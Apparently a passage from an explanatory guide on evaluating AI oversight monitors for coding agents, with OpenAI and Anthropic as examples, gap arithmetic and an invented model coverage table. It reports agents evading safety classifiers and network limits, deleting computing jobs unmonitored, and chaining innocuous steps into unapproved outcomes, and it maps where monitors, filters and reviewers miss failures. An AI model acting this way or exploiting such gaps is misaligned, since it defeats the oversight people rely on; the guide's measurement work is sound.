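OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026. The monitor reads the full transcript, including the agent's reasoning, and covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. According to IT Brief UK, it had processed tens of millions of transcripts in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately.

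A monitor can flag every failure that employees reported and still miss most failures. Suppose agents cause 1,000 failures, of which 100 are blatant and 900 subtle. The monitor catches all the blatant ones and 90 of the subtle ones, and employees report 20 failures, all blatant. The monitor has flagged all 20 reported failures but only 19% of all failures. GovAI makes the same point.

The lack of alerts at the highest level is also hard to interpret, because a monitor that couldn't detect scheming would produce none either. Outside tests provide better evidence, and a three-week stress test that METR published in October 2026 found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system.

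The system cards Anthropic publishes about its models give the frequency of incidents. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. For Mythos 5.1, it gives the same upper limit for the incidents its monitoring found.

These figures include only the incidents that Anthropic detected, so they can't be used to calculate the miss rate. They are also measured per completion, which is a single response, and a long transcript contains many completions. If a transcript has 200 completions and each incident affects only one, a rate just below 0.01% could mean an incident in almost 2% of transcripts.

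### From the transcript to the human reviewer

A flag is useful only if it reaches somebody who acts on it. The share of failures that get this far is

share read × share flagged × share that passes the filters × share that reviewers escalate

where each share refers to the failures that are left after the previous stage. If the monitor reads half of the failures and flags 90% of those, the filters keep 80%, and reviewers escalate 90%, the whole system catches 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 32% of failures. A company that reported only the monitor's detection rate would publish 90%.

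Besides the failures that Anthropic's monitors miss, described above, some never reach a monitor, and others get lost after a monitor flags them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises how much of Anthropic's internal traffic its monitors read. One monitor reads every response with extended thinking from common agent software. Another, which also reads the prompts, covers 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest.

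The summary also describes an agent that deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. No monitor covered that agent, and people found out only because the jobs were gone. Later in August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the sampling rates may already be out of date.

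A low sampling rate is less serious if an agent misbehaves repeatedly and one detection is enough to start an investigation. A monitor that samples each act independently at a rate of 0.2% has an 18% chance of reading at least one of 100 harmful acts. A coverage claim should therefore make clear whether it refers to single acts or to catching an agent at least once.

A filter discards 95% of the flags from one of the monitors. To test the filter, Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic. The filter passed on four of them, which is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. GovAI says that Anthropic doesn't report how many synthetic attacks reach human review, but this statement either overlooks the small test or predates it. Anthropic says that it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real problems they discard. In two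 real incidents where Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many computing jobs, the monitor flagged the exchanges, but the rest of the pipeline didn't bring them to anyone's attention.

Human reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes rejected warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer. Reviewers of agent transcripts could easily make the same mistake if they see many false alarms. The simplest way to test the monitor and the reviewers together is to inject anomalies into ordinary traffic and record how many the reviewers escalate and how long that takes.

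### A model coverage statement

The statement below uses the invented results of the file-deletion sweep. The percentages in brackets are 95% intervals, each for a single level.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Version 3.2 with prompt 14. Reads the full transcript once, after the agent finishes |
| Watched agent | Server-maintenance agent, version 7 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.62. At this threshold, the monitor flags 12 of 1,000 separate clean transcripts, or 1.2% (0.6–2.1%) |
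| Anomaly family | One deletion outside the two folders the user allows, in a 60-step transcript |
| Hosts | 100 maintenance transcripts, drawn at random from October 2026 and reused at every level |
| Detection by position, neutral comment | Step 5: 70% (60–79%)<br>Step 15: 52% (42–62%)<br>Step 30: 35% (26–45%)<br>Step 45: 50% (40–60%)<br>Step 55: 75% (65–83%) |
| Detection by comment, step 30 | "Outside the folders": 60% (50–70%)<br>"No permission": 95% (89–98%) |
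| Controls | Flags 5 of 100 authorised deletions at each position, and 80 of 100 transcripts where the agent says it has no permission but only lists the file |
| Untested combinations | Open admissions at any step except 30; any position in longer or shorter transcripts |
| Other gaps | Deletions through scripts, several deletions in one transcript, requests in other languages |
| Real failures | No comparison yet, so no estimate of the overall miss rate |
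| Human review | Outside this test |
| Test date | 16 November 2026 |

A reader can use this table to check a shorter claim about the same monitor. Here is a weak statement, corrected line by line:

| Weak line | Corrected line |
|---|---|
| The monitor catches 95% of unauthorised deletions. | At step 30, the monitor flags 95% of unauthorised deletions if the agent says it has no permission, and 35% if the agent makes a neutral comment. |
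| It works anywhere in the transcript. | With a neutral comment, detection ranges from 35% to 75% across five positions in 60-step transcripts. We have not tried other lengths. |
| False alarms are negligible. | The monitor flags 1.2% of clean maintenance transcripts. It also flags 80% of transcripts in which the agent says it has no permission but deletes nothing. |
| Our staff review every alarm. | We have not measured how many correct alarms our staff dismiss. |
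| Extensive testing shows that it stops rogue agents. | In November 2026, we tested version 3.2 on one kind of deletion. The monitor runs after the agent finishes, so it can't prevent the deletion. |

### When to test again

A monitor needs a complete new test when the model inside it changes. When Anthropic switched one of its monitors to a version that reasons before it answers, detection rose from 70% to 93% on a benchmark where agents had completed a secret side task. On another set of transcripts, which began with 200,000 tokens of harmless work, detection went from 68% to 63%, a difference that could easily be chance. The new version also flagged 1% of internal traffic, up from 0.3%, so the benchmark gain may be partly due to a greater overall tendency to flag.

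A new prompt also requires a complete test, because changing one sentence can shift the balance between misses and false alarms. A new threshold takes less work if the tester has saved the monitor's scores, because they can recalculate the detection and false alarm rates without running the monitor again. A monitor that outputs only yes or no has no scores to save, so the tester has to rerun it.

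A new version of the watched agent can make the old results irrelevant even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI's long-running model took sequences of steps in which every step looked acceptable but the outcome was one nobody would have approved. Tests on single actions were therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch these sequences. After such a change, the tester should take new hosts from the new agent's transcripts, rerun the sweep, look for new families and estimate the shares again. If only the filters or review rules change, the tester only needs to send injected anomalies through the whole path again.

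A hosted model can change without notice, so the tester should run a small, fixed set of cases every week and repeat the full sweep if the results shift.

Tuning the monitor on the test families undermines the claim in a different way. Suppose the tester sees the poor result at step 30 and adds "check every deletion in /srv/reports" to the prompt. Detection in the sweep rises from 35% to 95%, but the monitor is no better at catching an agent that deletes files from /srv/invoices, so the measured miss rate for the family has fallen much further than the real one.

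Choosing between prompts has a similar, milder effect. If 20 prompts all have a true detection rate of 80%, and the tester tries each on 50 different cases, the best one will score about 90% on average. The tester should then measure the winning prompt on new cases and report only that result.

To avoid this problem, the tester needs separate material for development and for the final test. Anthropic says that when correcting its models' behaviour, it treats monitoring and audits as a test set and doesn't train against them. When they reveal a problem, staff build a small evaluation that recreates it, use that to develop a fix, and take the training data for the fix from a third source. Someone tuning a monitor could likewise develop it on some hosts, folders and kinds of fault and keep others for the final test. If they then change the monitor because of the final result, they need a new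 final test.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be of low severity. But incidents like these had prompted the new system, so the replay doesn't measure how often it would detect new problems. Xu and Tao's repaired test suite has the same limitation.
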